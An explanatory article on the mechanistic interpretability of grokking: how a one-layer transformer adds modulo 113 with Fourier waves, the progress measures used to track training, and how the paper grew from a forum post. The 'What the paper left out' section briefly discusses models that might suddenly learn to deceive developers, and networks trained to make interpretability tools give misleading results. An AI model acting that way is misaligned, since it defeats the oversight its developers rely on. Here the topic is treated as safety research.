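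| Keep only the cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) terms of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | −77% |
| Replace the logits with the five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | −80% |
| Delete the ten W_L directions | 5.27 | about 20 million times higher |

A loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ means that the network typically assigns the wrong answers a combined probability of about one in four million. Without the ten directions, the loss is higher than 4.73, which is the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The remaining activations contain no usable information about the sum, but they still make the network assign some answers a higher probability than others.

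Nanda and colleagues also deleted frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it. This fits the explanation that the network needs several waves to separate the correct answer from its near misses.

The percentage changes deserve less weight than the contrast between a loss near 10⁻⁷ and one of 5.27. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the connection that bypasses the neurons, the loss rose almost fourfold, to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. They treated the increase as negligible because the baseline was so small and accuracy didn't change. By the same reasoning, a fall of 50% or 77% makes little practical difference, though it does show that the deleted material was unnecessary.

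Deleting the output of the attention heads raises the loss to 24.3, which confirms that attention is essential. This is expected, because no other route carries a and b to the equals sign. Deleting the connection that bypasses the heads raises the loss to 19.1. This is more surprising, because that connection carries only the vector for the equals sign, which is the same for every question. Removing it shifts each neuron's input by a fixed amount, which changes where the ReLU cuts off the neuron's waves. The 0.5 in the idealised neuron ReLU(0.5 + cos x + cos y) is a constant of this kind.

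The ablations have limits too. Editing the logits tests only the end of the computation, so it cannot show how the network produced the logits. The formulas for the 433 neurons came from the outputs of those same neurons, so substituting the formulas shows that the unexplained part of each output is unimportant, but not how the neuron produced the rest.

### Why a deletion can lower the loss

Removing most of the Fourier terms from the network's logits improves its performance because training used only 30% of the questions. Remnants of the memorized solution can help on those questions but can shift the logits arbitrarily on the others. In the mainline model, the loss stays slightly lower on the training questions than on the test questions. Nanda found that this difference disappears when only the key-frequency waves remain.

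Random shifts do harm even when they average out to zero. When the loss is small, a wrong answer adds about e^(−g) to it, where g is the gap between the correct logit and the wrong one. Suppose the gap is 16, but noise reduces it to 14 on half the questions and raises it to 18 on the other half. The average contribution is then

$$\frac{e^{-14}+e^{-18}}{2} = e^{-16}\cdot\frac{e^{2}+e^{-2}}{2} \approx 3.76\,e^{-16}$$

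The questions with a smaller gap raise the loss more than the others lower it. Removing the noise in this example would lower the loss by 73%, about as much as the larger improvements in the table.

### Testing the steps together

Nanda and colleagues replaced one kind of component at a time, so each replacement could be harmless alone even if errors would build up when one approximate step fed the next. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues pointed out this gap in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) and called the evidence other than the ablations "primarily observational".

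They divided the mainline model into three stages: the embedding, the attention heads with the first half of the neuron layer, and everything after that. They wrote the proposed algorithm as a short program with the same three stages, then fitted linear maps to convert the network's activations into the program's values and back. They could then run the program for the first one or two stages and let the network finish the calculation.

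In Palumbo and colleagues' test, the combined system gave the same answer as the original network every time, so its approximations did not add up to wrong answers. The upper end of the confidence interval for its error rate was 0.0335%.

The values inside the network matched less well. When Palumbo and colleagues rounded the cosines and sines of the sum to one decimal place, the program and the network disagreed. They agreed only under a looser standard, which treats two sets of values as equivalent if they have the same effect on the final answer. This is unsurprising given the FVE figures. If a wave of height 1 has an FVE of 95%, the typical error is about 0.16, and ten such values have to match at once.

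The match for the embedding is also weak evidence. The embedding has 128 coordinates for only 113 numbers, so a fitted linear map can recover almost any function of the input, whether or not the network uses it.

### Other trained networks

All these results could have been peculiar to one training run. Nanda and colleagues therefore trained four more networks with the same design and different random seeds, which change the starting weights. Each had three or four key frequencies:

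| Seed | Key frequencies | Test loss | Key frequencies removed | All others removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

No frequency appears in all four, so the algorithm doesn't depend on a particular set of frequencies. The weighted sums of neurons again matched the cosine and sine of the sum of the two inputs, with 92.7% to 99.3% of the variance explained.

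They also varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus. Some networks used dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off each neuron at random with probability p during training, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. The next table shows how well a sum of cosines at the key frequencies fits the logits, and how well single waves fit the weighted sums of neurons, averaged within each network:

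| Networks | Runs | Key frequencies per run | FVE of logits | Average FVE of neuron sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 90% of the questions for training | 6 | 2–5 | 63.9–99.0% | 83.3–98.9% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84.0–91.8% | 71.9–95.2% |
| P = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88.5–98.2% | 90.2–98.3% |
| P = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95.2–98.5% | 94.7–98.1% |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 3 | 5–7 | 86.1–89.4% | 85.6–88.9% |
| Dropout, p = 0.2 | 3 | 8–9 | 71.3–74.2% | 65.0–71.4% |

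The fit is close for P = 109 and generally good for P = 53. It is looser for two-layer networks, which were also less accurate in some runs. The fit is weakest overall for networks trained with dropout at p = 0.2, and none of the networks trained with dropout has an embedding with only a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces them to keep redundant copies of their computation.

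The 63.9% comes from a single network, trained on 80% of the questions, for which Nanda and colleagues identified only two key frequencies, 38 and 41. Two cosines of equal weight at those frequencies would place the closest wrong answers 0.15 below the correct one, compared with 2.41 for the mainline model's five frequencies. Yet the network's test loss was only 5.83 × 10⁻⁷, so it probably uses something that the two-cosine description leaves out. Nanda and colleagues don't discuss the case.

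"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" concludes that every network that had weight decay and generalized implements some variation of Fourier multiplication. Its tables support the narrower claim that waves at a few frequencies recur across the networks with weight decay and that sums of cosines usually describe their logits well. Networks with constant attention can produce similar logits with the Pizza algorithm, so these results cannot establish that all the networks multiply their waves in the same way.

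### How complete the explanation is

Nanda and colleagues write in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. That claim is fair for the sequence of steps from inputs to answer, but parts of the network remain unexplained.

The embedding also contains a sixth frequency, 31, which the neurons don't use. Nanda noticed that frequencies 25 and 31 seemed to compete between epochs 12,000 and 14,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data, here a single step), so frequency 31 may be left over from an earlier stage. Another 79 neurons aren't closely described by any single-frequency formula. The ablations show that the network can add without the part of these neurons' activity that falls outside the algorithm, but they don't show why training preserved it.

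Yip and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the 2023 paper left the neuron layer a black box, because it described the layer's inputs and outputs but not how the ReLUs turn one into the other. The paper's formula for each neuron summarises that neuron's outputs on all 12,769 questions. A fuller explanation would predict the neurons' combined output from the weights, without running every question. Yip and colleagues later gave such an explanation for networks with constant attention.

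Nanda's original run lasted 50,000 epochs, but the analysis used weights from before about epoch 43,000, when the network changed again. The training loss fell slightly, the test loss rose, and the attention heads began to give substantial weight to the equals sign, which they had previously almost ignored. The simplification that treats attention as a choice between only a and b therefore applies to the earlier weights and may fail for the later ones. Nanda didn't investigate the cause of the change.

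The largest omission is the memorizing solution, which lets the network answer the training questions correctly early in training without the waves. Nobody worked out how it works. Nanda listed this as an open problem and suggested starting with networks trained on random answers, where there is no pattern to learn. Researchers can therefore track the waves in detail as the network switches from memorizing to adding, but they can measure memorization only by how well the network performs without the waves.

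## The training run seen through progress measures

A network that has memorized its training questions and one that adds with waves both have 100% training accuracy and training loss close to zero, so neither curve shows which method a network is using. Test loss isn't enough to distinguish them either, because it depends on the whole network. An adding circuit may already be partly formed while memorized material still causes wrong answers to unseen questions.

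Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished algorithm to measure the two methods separately. They split the logits into the waves the algorithm needs and everything else, then computed the loss with one part or the other removed. They repeated this for snapshots of the weights from throughout training.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The calculation begins by running a snapshot of the network on all 12,769 questions. This gives a 113-by-113 table of logits for each possible answer c, with a row for each a and a column for each b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform, applied along the rows and then along the columns, rewrites each table as a sum of 12,769 terms, each a multiple of a wave in a times a wave in b. The calculation then sets some of these terms to zero and reverses the transform to get edited logits. Applying softmax and the usual loss formula to the edited logits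 gives a new loss.

Restricted loss is the loss the network would have if its output contained only the constant and the 20 products that make up cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed from the output.

The restriction to training questions matters because memorization helps only on questions the network has seen. On test questions, a network without its waves would do badly at every stage, whether or not it had memorized anything. On training questions, excluded loss stays low while the memorized solution alone is enough, and rises as the network comes to depend on the waves. Deleting the waves barely affects memorization. If a memorized solution were spread evenly over all 12,769 products, the 20 deleted ones would contain about 0.16% of it.

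| Measure | Part of the logits | Questions | Low when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | all | training | either method works |
| Test loss | all | test | the waves work and little else interferes |
| Restricted loss | key-frequency waves | any | the waves work |
| Excluded loss | all except those waves | training | memorization works |

Two further quantities come from the weights. The first is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here it measures how unequally the weights of the embedding and the neuron-logit map are distributed over the frequencies. It is the average difference between two sizes picked at random, divided by twice the average size. For n sizes with average x̄, and with the sum running over all pairs i and j,

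$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{x}}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

G is 0 if all frequencies are equally large, and 1 − 5/56, or 0.91, if five of 56 are equally large and the rest are zero. In the finished networks for P = 109, G was 0.68 to 0.78 for the embedding and 0.82 to 0.86 for the neuron-logit map. The second quantity is the sum of all squared weights, which weight decay reduces.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

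The mainline run lasted 40,000 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and all the training questions in every step. Nanda and colleagues divide the part of the run that matters into three phases:

| Curve | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | falls a little further |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
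| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficients | roughly flat | rise slowly | rise sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls together with training loss. The network would do just as well on its training examples with the key frequencies removed, so it isn't using them yet.

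Over the next 8,000 epochs, the ordinary loss curves stay almost level, but the network changes how it answers the training questions. Excluded loss rises, which means that the memorized solution alone works less well on them. Training loss stays flat because the waves make up the difference. The coefficients of the five cosines in the logits grow gradually over the run, and removing the frequencies one at a time also shows a gradual change. The sum of squared weights falls, which suggests that weight decay drives the shift from memorization to the waves.

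In the cleanup phase, the network removes what is left of the memorized solution. Its weights shrink quickly and become concentrated on a few frequencies. The main surprise of the analysis was that accuracy on unseen questions jumps only in this phase, after the network has already learned to add.

An invented example shows how a working circuit can have so little effect on accuracy. Suppose the waves put the correct answer 5 points ahead of all 112 wrong ones, but memorized leftovers shift every logit on unseen questions at random, with a standard deviation of 10. On average, about 40 wrong answers then score higher than the correct one, and the network is right only about 3% of the time. If the leftovers shrink to a standard deviation of 1, the network is right about 98% of the time, although the waves are no stronger. The real network behaved similarly. When Nanda and colleagues kept only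 the key-frequency waves in the logits of earlier snapshots, accuracy went up.

However, the circuit was still incomplete when cleanup began. Restricted loss starts to fall before test loss does, but its curve bends at about the time grokking begins. Nanda placed its steepest fall between epochs 8,000 and 12,000, only slightly ahead of the fall in test loss. Excluded loss is better evidence of early progress because it rises throughout the long plateau.

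The four other runs with the same design went through the same three phases. All five networks finished memorizing around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

Nanda and colleagues write in their abstract that grokking is gradual "rather than being a sudden shift", which is true of the circuit's growth but not of the change in performance. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applies a test from statistical physics to modular addition, comparing systems of different sizes to distinguish a true transition from a smooth crossover, and its results strongly disfavour a smooth crossover. Both findings can be true because a slow change in the balance between two parts of the logits can abruptly change which answer ranks first.

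### Evidence against a random walk

The mainline network moved toward the final algorithm for thousands of epochs while its test loss was flat, whereas Millidge's random-walk hypothesis does not require a network to improve internally before the jump. The network also trained without the random batches that were supposed to drive the walk.

Restricted loss depends on correct answers rather than closeness to the final weights. This matters because the researchers picked the five frequencies from the finished network, and any random walk gets closer to the place where it ends, so hindsight could make the progress look more directed than it was. For comparison, the networks trained without weight decay also memorized the training data, but their excluded loss never rose and they never generalized.

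There is therefore strong evidence against an undirected search, but it doesn't exclude the directed drift toward smaller weights that Boursier and colleagues and Musat describe in their later theories.

### Measuring without the finished network

To find the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the final neuron-logit map and selected the frequencies with sizeable coefficients. This method needs the finished network, so it can't be used while a run is in progress. As an alternative, they suggest computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, and they report that the resulting plots look broadly similar. This removes the need to know in advance which frequencies the network will use, but it still requires knowing that the network will use waves and having its logits for every possible input.

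A more recent measure, the Fourier fraction, doesn't require selecting frequencies. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) average each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum and calculate how much of the neurons' total variance these averages explain. The fraction would be 1 if every neuron responded only to a + b. Even an idealised network that separates the answers as widely as possible scores only 0.4, because its neurons also produce waves in a − b, 2a and 2b.

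Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested it on networks with one hidden layer and no attention, trained to add modulo 31 with a different optimizer. In all 20 runs, between updates 4,500 and 12,000, training accuracy stayed at 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same period, test accuracy rose from zero to above 90% and the Fourier fraction from about 0.02 to 0.12.

They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons at each stage, using only the training pairs, without installing it in the network. This substitute reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The neurons therefore contained the information needed to generalize long before the network's own output layer used it well. This result broadly agrees with the mainline run, but it points to the output layer rather than leftover memorization as the source of the delay.

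### Other tasks

Restricted and excluded loss depend on the algorithm for one task. For other modular operations, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, proposed two measures computed from the weights. Fourier Frequency Density is the share of sine and cosine components that are more than half the size of the largest. Fourier Coefficient Ratio compares the sine and cosine components at each frequency, and is low when one dominates. Frequency Density works for addition, where few frequencies survive, and Coefficient Ratio works for multiplication, where the network uses all frequencies but favours cosines.

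So the right measure still depends on the operation, and for some harder polynomials Furuta and colleagues found no clear Fourier pattern. They also say the two measures fall as test accuracy improves, which makes the measures more useful for describing grokking than for predicting it.

Not every task shows a long period of visible progress. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The correct rule forms a checkerboard on the table of inputs, so they could calculate restricted loss by keeping only the checkerboard part of the output. In the four runs they examined, restricted loss started to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. In one example run, the plateau had lasted for thousands of epochs by then. The distance the weights had moved, a measure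 Barak and colleagues used for sparse parity, was no better, because it levelled off early in training.

### Whether the measures are causally linked to the jump

Nanda and colleagues require a progress measure to change before the jump, vary more smoothly than performance does, and be "causally linked" to the jump. Restricted and excluded loss meet the first two conditions in the mainline run, but whether they meet the third is harder to assess.

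The ablations show that the finished network depends on the waves. At earlier snapshots, deleting everything except the waves raises accuracy, so the deleted material was lowering accuracy at that time. Both results come from editing the output of a frozen network, so neither shows that faster growth of the waves during training would make the jump happen earlier. Testing that would require strengthening or suppressing the waves partway through a run, continuing training, and seeing whether the jump moved. Nanda and colleagues report no such experiment. The runs without weight decay don't isolate the effect of the waves, because removing weight decay also affects the memorized solution.

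*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines a progress measure more loosely, as a number that changes continuously as a mechanism forms and can therefore track the mechanism before behaviour changes. This definition has no causal condition, and restricted and excluded loss easily meet it.

Lin and Wang came closer to a causal test by intervening during training. They saved the complete state of a run, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, returned it to its original value, and recorded when the network generalized. They repeated this from points throughout the plateau, in 70 runs on three tasks, including addition modulo 67. Early in the plateau, the size and direction of the change had no consistent relation to when the network generalized. Later, increases brought generalization forward and decreases delayed it, with larger changes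 having larger effects. On the even-and-odd task, this pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, although the overall size of the weights hardly changed during the plateau.

These experiments show that weight decay affects when the jump happens, and that this effect becomes regular before performance improves. They don't isolate the effect of the adding circuit, since weight decay acts on every weight. The method also takes a lot of computation. The full study ran 239,260 separate continuations of training, and each result became available only after the network had generalized.

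### Measures that don't depend on the task

Nobody knows the algorithms behind many of the things larger models do. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggested looking for measures that don't depend on the task and testing them on small networks that researchers already understand.

The total size of the weights is the simplest candidate for a progress measure. It began to fall early in the mainline run, but *ILDR* (2026) reports that it typically changes only at or after the transition. *ILDR* proposes measuring how cleanly the model separates its internal representations of different answers.

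Another candidate is the local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. It describes how much freedom the weights have near a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, apart from a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. For two weights x and y with loss x² + y², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just x², y can take any value in the neighbourhood. The settings then form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ = 1/2. A lower coefficient means that more settings work almost equally well, and the theory associates this with better performance on new data.

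*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) estimated the coefficient while training two-layer networks, whose neurons square their input, on addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, the coefficient rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen questions improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate used only training data and no knowledge of the waves. Panickssery and Vaintrob had seen similar results in 2023.

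The local learning coefficient rises and then falls, which makes it harder to interpret during a run than a measure that moves in one direction. Its final value is also hard to interpret because it grows with both P and the number of neurons. A simpler estimate of the average curvature of the loss followed nearly the same path until the end of grokking and then diverged, so the local learning coefficient added little to detecting the transition in this experiment. Cullen and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

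*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that in modular arithmetic experiments, curvature perpendicular to the main path of the weights began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. Suppressing the part of the gradient that points off this path prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature didn't speed it up. Rising curvature may therefore help predict grokking without being enough to cause it.

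### Predicting when the jump will come

A progress measure that changes early doesn't by itself tell us when the transition will happen. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general notion of a critical point that would let them predict it. Singular learning theory hasn't yet supplied one. Cullen and colleagues use the theory to compare the memorizing and generalizing solutions, and treat when training moves between them as a separate question. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) addresses the timing with a formula borrowed from the theory of chemical reaction rates. Its analysis of addition modulo 53 covers only the 168 runs that grokked, about a third of the total, so it can't be used to predict which runs will grok.

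*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) argues that earlier work on warning signs never scored them as forecasts, with a stated lead time and a controlled rate of false alarms. Howe assembled 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. For the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the grokking delay. It failed on runs in which changes to training had broken the usual link between weight size and generalization.

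On the algorithmic tasks, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5%. Some networks there had formed the complete structure but couldn't generalize, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump. The mainline run suggests how this can happen, since answers computed from its waves alone were already correct on questions that the whole network still got wrong.

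## From forum post to conference paper

The August 2022 post used restricted and excluded loss only as supporting evidence. Nanda's main claim was about phase changes, which are sudden improvements during training. Over the following months, three more authors joined the project, and the two measures became the subject of a conference paper. The post and the paper analyse the same network and give the same explanation of how it adds. They differ in their main finding, the number of networks they test and the amount of speculation they include.

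### A holiday project

Nanda had worked on interpretability at Anthropic before he turned to modular addition. In *Interlude*, a short note on his website, he wrote that he had left that job a few months earlier, had been taking time off, and had now published the first results of his independent research. He admits in the post that he started the project because he was on holiday and couldn't leave the puzzle alone, and that he thought of reasons why it mattered afterwards. The FTX regrantor program, in which a charitable fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX let selected people award grants, funded the work.

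Lieberum began the work by reproducing grokking on modular subtraction, then found that it also occurs in a transformer with one layer and no LayerNorm. OpenAI's networks had two layers, so using one left much less computation to trace. Removing LayerNorm also helped, because its rescaling depends on every entry of a vector and would have made it hard to follow one wave separately from the others. Lieberum also noticed that the network's activations and weights were highly periodic, which strongly suggested that the Fourier transform was the right tool.

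Nanda then worked out the algorithm. He told Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that it took him a week and a half of staring at the weights and another week or two of refinement. The method seemed obvious to him in hindsight, but he stressed that it had not been obvious beforehand. He calls the algorithm new in the post, but in a footnote he limits this to "new to me" and mentions a friend who had come up with it independently while exploring grokking.

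### From August 2022 to May 2023

Nanda and Lieberum published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on 15 August 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site about making AI systems do what their developers intend. The post linked to a Colab notebook, a document that combines text with code that readers can run in a web browser. The notebook had the code, the interactive graphs and most of the technical detail, and Nanda regarded it as the actual paper and the post as an overview. He asked for feedback, including arguments that notebooks are a terrible format for papers.

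Nanda and his coauthors submitted the expanded version to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers and requires authors to certify that their submission contains no link that would identify them. They had little anonymity in this case, because anyone who searched for the topic could find the post. Even so, Filan, who recorded his interview with Nanda while the paper was under review, had to ask him who the other authors were.

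According to Nanda, arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, twice rejected the paper he wrote with colleagues before it appeared there on 12 January 2023. ICLR accepted it, and OpenReview, the site that handles the conference's reviewing, lists it with a publication date of 1 February 2023 and the label "notable top 25%". The conference took place in Kigali, Rwanda, from 1 to 5 May. The programme lists the paper as an in-person oral presentation, although Nanda usually calls it a spotlight.

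### A change of subject

The first half of the post is about phase changes. Nanda proposes that circuits generally form abruptly, and that this appears as grokking when training data is limited and regularization favours the general solution. He supports the idea with four small tasks, then explains in detail the one he had fully worked out, modular addition. In the paper, modular addition takes up nearly all of the main text. The other three tasks are in Appendix D, and the phase-change explanation is in Appendix E, under the heading "Further speculations on grokking".

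Nanda opens the major sections of the post with a note on how confident he is. He is fairly sure of the algorithm and less sure why it develops as it does, and he warns that his explanation of grokking "could easily be totally wrong". The paper has no such notes and instead puts the speculation at the back. Someone who reads only the paper's main text therefore sees fewer guesses, but also misses most of what Nanda had called his most important claim.

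Some of the measures changed too. In the post, Nanda called restricted loss "trig loss" and calculated excluded loss by removing one frequency at a time. The paper's main version of excluded loss removes all five frequencies together, which is a stronger test because removing only one leaves four that still favour the correct answer. The single-frequency plots are in an appendix. The paper also adds the Gini coefficient, which measures how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies.

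The division of the training run changed most:

| Stage in the post | Epochs | Phase in the paper | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,000 | Memorization | 0–1,400 |
| Interpolation | 1,000–9,000 | Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 |
| Generalisation | 8,000–12,000 | No separate phase | |
| Cleaning up noise | 9,000–13,000 | Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 |
| Stability | from 13,000 | Stable period, not counted as a phase | from 14,000 |

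In the post, the generalisation stage is the period when restricted loss falls most steeply. Nanda took this fall as a sign that the adding circuit develops rapidly, which fitted his hypothesis about phase changes, though he admits that he formed the hypothesis after seeing the results. In the paper, the same fall spans the end of circuit formation and the start of cleanup. Nanda and his co-authors conclude from the curve that the circuit develops steadily and forms well before grokking.

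The overlapping stages describe that curve better. Nanda more or less conceded this on AXRP, saying that restricted loss also drops a good deal during cleanup, so the line between the last two phases is not "perfectly pure". But the paper's claim of gradual progress also relies on excluded loss, which rises throughout the long plateau. Nanda reported this rise in the post as well.

In the post, Nanda writes that the smooth development of the circuits disproves Millidge's random-walk hypothesis. Appendix E of the paper makes only the weaker claim that the network did not find its solution by chance, and says that random drift may explain part of how circuits get started.

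Even the paper's abstract has two versions. In the preprint, Nanda and colleagues name the three phases and end by claiming that grokking is gradual. On the conference site, they omit both points and end by claiming that it is possible to fully reverse engineer a trained network and that doing so helps explain how it learned.

### More networks, and a shorter account of the spikes

The post's evidence comes mainly from one network. Nanda had looked at several others, though not exhaustively, and his list of future work included training with more random seeds and other kinds of regularization. The paper does both. Besides the mainline model, its tables cover 31 networks that learned to generalize, four with the original design and 27 with a modified design.

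Some attempts to produce grokking failed. With P = 401 and 30% of the questions used for training, the networks generalized immediately, whatever weight decay the researchers tried. They also generalized immediately with 20% of the questions, but never with 5% or 10%. Grokking therefore needs a suitable amount of data, and the post's single example could not show how narrow the suitable range might be.

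The paper shortened other material from the post, including its explanation of slingshots, the sudden spikes in loss that Thilak and co-workers had linked to grokking. Nanda traced the spikes in his own runs to rounding. Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network with 32 bits, and at that precision the standard calculation can't return a non-zero loss smaller than about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ for a single question. Once a network has memorized its training data very well, the loss on some questions rounds to zero. So does the gradient, and those questions effectively drop out of the training set. The network's answers to them can then drift until they are wrong, as its answers to unseen questions are. Because the optimizer averages recent gradients, the drift continues for a while after the error shows up in the loss, and the loss jumps.

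Nanda removed the spikes from his one-layer runs by calculating the loss in 64-bit precision, and the networks still grokked, so grokking doesn't require spikes, at least with weight decay. He also saw rarer, milder spikes at 64 bits when each step used only part of the training data, so rounding isn't their only cause. The paper keeps the conclusion but mentions the mechanism only in parentheses, although precision matters for its own results because several losses in its ablations are below 1.19 × 10⁻⁷.

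### What the paper left out

The post has a section on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Nanda argues that if circuits tend to appear abruptly, a larger model might also abruptly gain a dangerous ability, such as deceiving its developers. Developers who test a model throughout training hope to notice deception while the model is still bad at it, and a sudden change would deprive them of that warning. He calls this highly speculative and adds that many circuits might contribute to such an ability, in which case it could still develop gradually.

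A second argument, which depends less on phase changes, is that good performance is weak evidence about a network's method. Researchers couldn't tell from the modular addition network's training loss whether it was memorizing or adding. Similarly, a deceptive system could give exactly the answers a trustworthy one would, so its developers would need to examine its internals to tell the difference. But the analogy doesn't show that the techniques used on a network with three input tokens would detect deception in a large model.

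Nanda also suggests training the small network directly on measures such as excluded loss, to see how it responds. He expects that a network trained to satisfy an interpretability tool would usually learn to make the tool give misleading results, and modular addition would let researchers observe this with little compute.

One forum commenter, orthonormal, called the post some of the most significant alignment work of recent years. Nanda replied that he would not put it in that category. The paper drops the post's discussion of deception. Its last appendix considers, only in general terms, whether progress measures could help predict new abilities in large models. The authors still submitted it to ICLR under the subject area that covers AI safety, fairness, privacy and interpretability.

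The other large omission is a list of projects for readers who wanted to try such research. Nanda thought the topic suited beginners because the networks are tiny and the experiments run in a notebook. For a first project, he recommended training a transformer on modular subtraction, working out the corresponding algorithm, and checking whether the weights implement it. Harder suggestions included interpreting the memorizing solution, explaining why only some frequencies survive, and looking for Fourier-style addition in large language models. He also offered to advise people and was looking to hire an assistant. A conference paper has little room for such material, though it was probably the most useful part of the post for newcomers.

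### Who did what

According to the paper's contribution statement, Nanda reverse engineered the mainline model, found the evidence for the algorithm, invented restricted and excluded loss, and divided the run into phases. Lieberum created the minimal network and found the periodicity. The post's two authors therefore produced the account of how the network adds.

The three new authors account for much of the difference between the texts. Jacob Steinhardt suggested organising the paper around progress measures, and edited and clarified the writing. Lawrence Chan shaped the argument and the technical writing, created the Gini measure, and analysed how far the results applied to other networks. Jess Smith ran experiments with other seeds, architectures and training settings. Nanda later said Chan did almost all the work of making the paper conform to academic conventions.

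Nanda accepted Filan's criticism that the measures can't be used to predict when a sudden change will come. He said that submitting to a conference had forced the authors to craft a narrative, and that he found the new framing less compelling than the alternatives but better suited to academic expectations.

### An objection about the optimizer

Forum comments also served as a kind of peer review. One commenter on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, dsj, argued that phase changes are an artifact of AdamW, the optimizer Nanda had used, and would not occur with plain gradient descent.

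The argument uses a model with 101 weights and 100 training examples. Each example i has a weight m_i of its own, which can store the answer to that example alone. One more weight, g, applies to every example and represents the general rule. If the correct output is always 1, the model fits its training data whenever

$$m_i + g = 1 \quad\text{for every } i$$

The model can satisfy this by memorizing (every m_i = 1 and g = 0), by generalizing (every m_i = 0 and g = 1), or by any mixture of the two. On an unseen example, whose own weight is still zero, the output is g.

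All the weights start at zero. Under plain gradient descent, g receives a push from all 100 examples and each m_i from only one, so g grows 100 times as fast. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so all 101 weights grow at about the same speed. Before weight decay has much effect, the two methods arrive at different mixtures:

| Method | Each m_i | g | Sum of squared weights | Output on an unseen example |
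|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1/101 | 100/101 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AdamW | 1/2 | 1/2 | 25.25 | 0.5 |

So plain gradient descent goes almost directly to the general rule, while AdamW memorizes half of each answer. According to dsj, weight decay would then slowly move AdamW from the second row towards the first, where the weights are smaller. This late move would be the phase change.

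On 19 January 2023, a week after the preprint appeared, dsj added a retraction at the top of the comment. The argument had assumed that when weight decay shrinks all the weights, the training loss pushes back harder on g than on the others, because g has the larger gradient. But AdamW's division removes that difference too, so the push is equal on all the weights and nothing moves the model out of the second row.

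dsj checked this with simulations. When every step used all 100 examples, as in the mainline run, AdamW treated g exactly like the other weights. With random batches of ten examples it did favour g, but from the start of training, so there was no delayed jump. dsj concluded that, with weak weight decay and no noise, AdamW does something close to minimising the largest single weight rather than the sum of squares. The second row already achieves this. If g and m_i must add up to 1, the larger of them can't be less than 1/2.

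Nanda gave a different answer on AXRP. Speaking from memory, he said that the general solution in dsj's model occupies a single weight, whereas the waves in the modular addition network are spread over many. This difference matters because AdamW rescales each weight separately. He also believed that the phase change occurs with plain gradient descent, but a collaborator had run that experiment with some difficulty, and he said he couldn't be confident.

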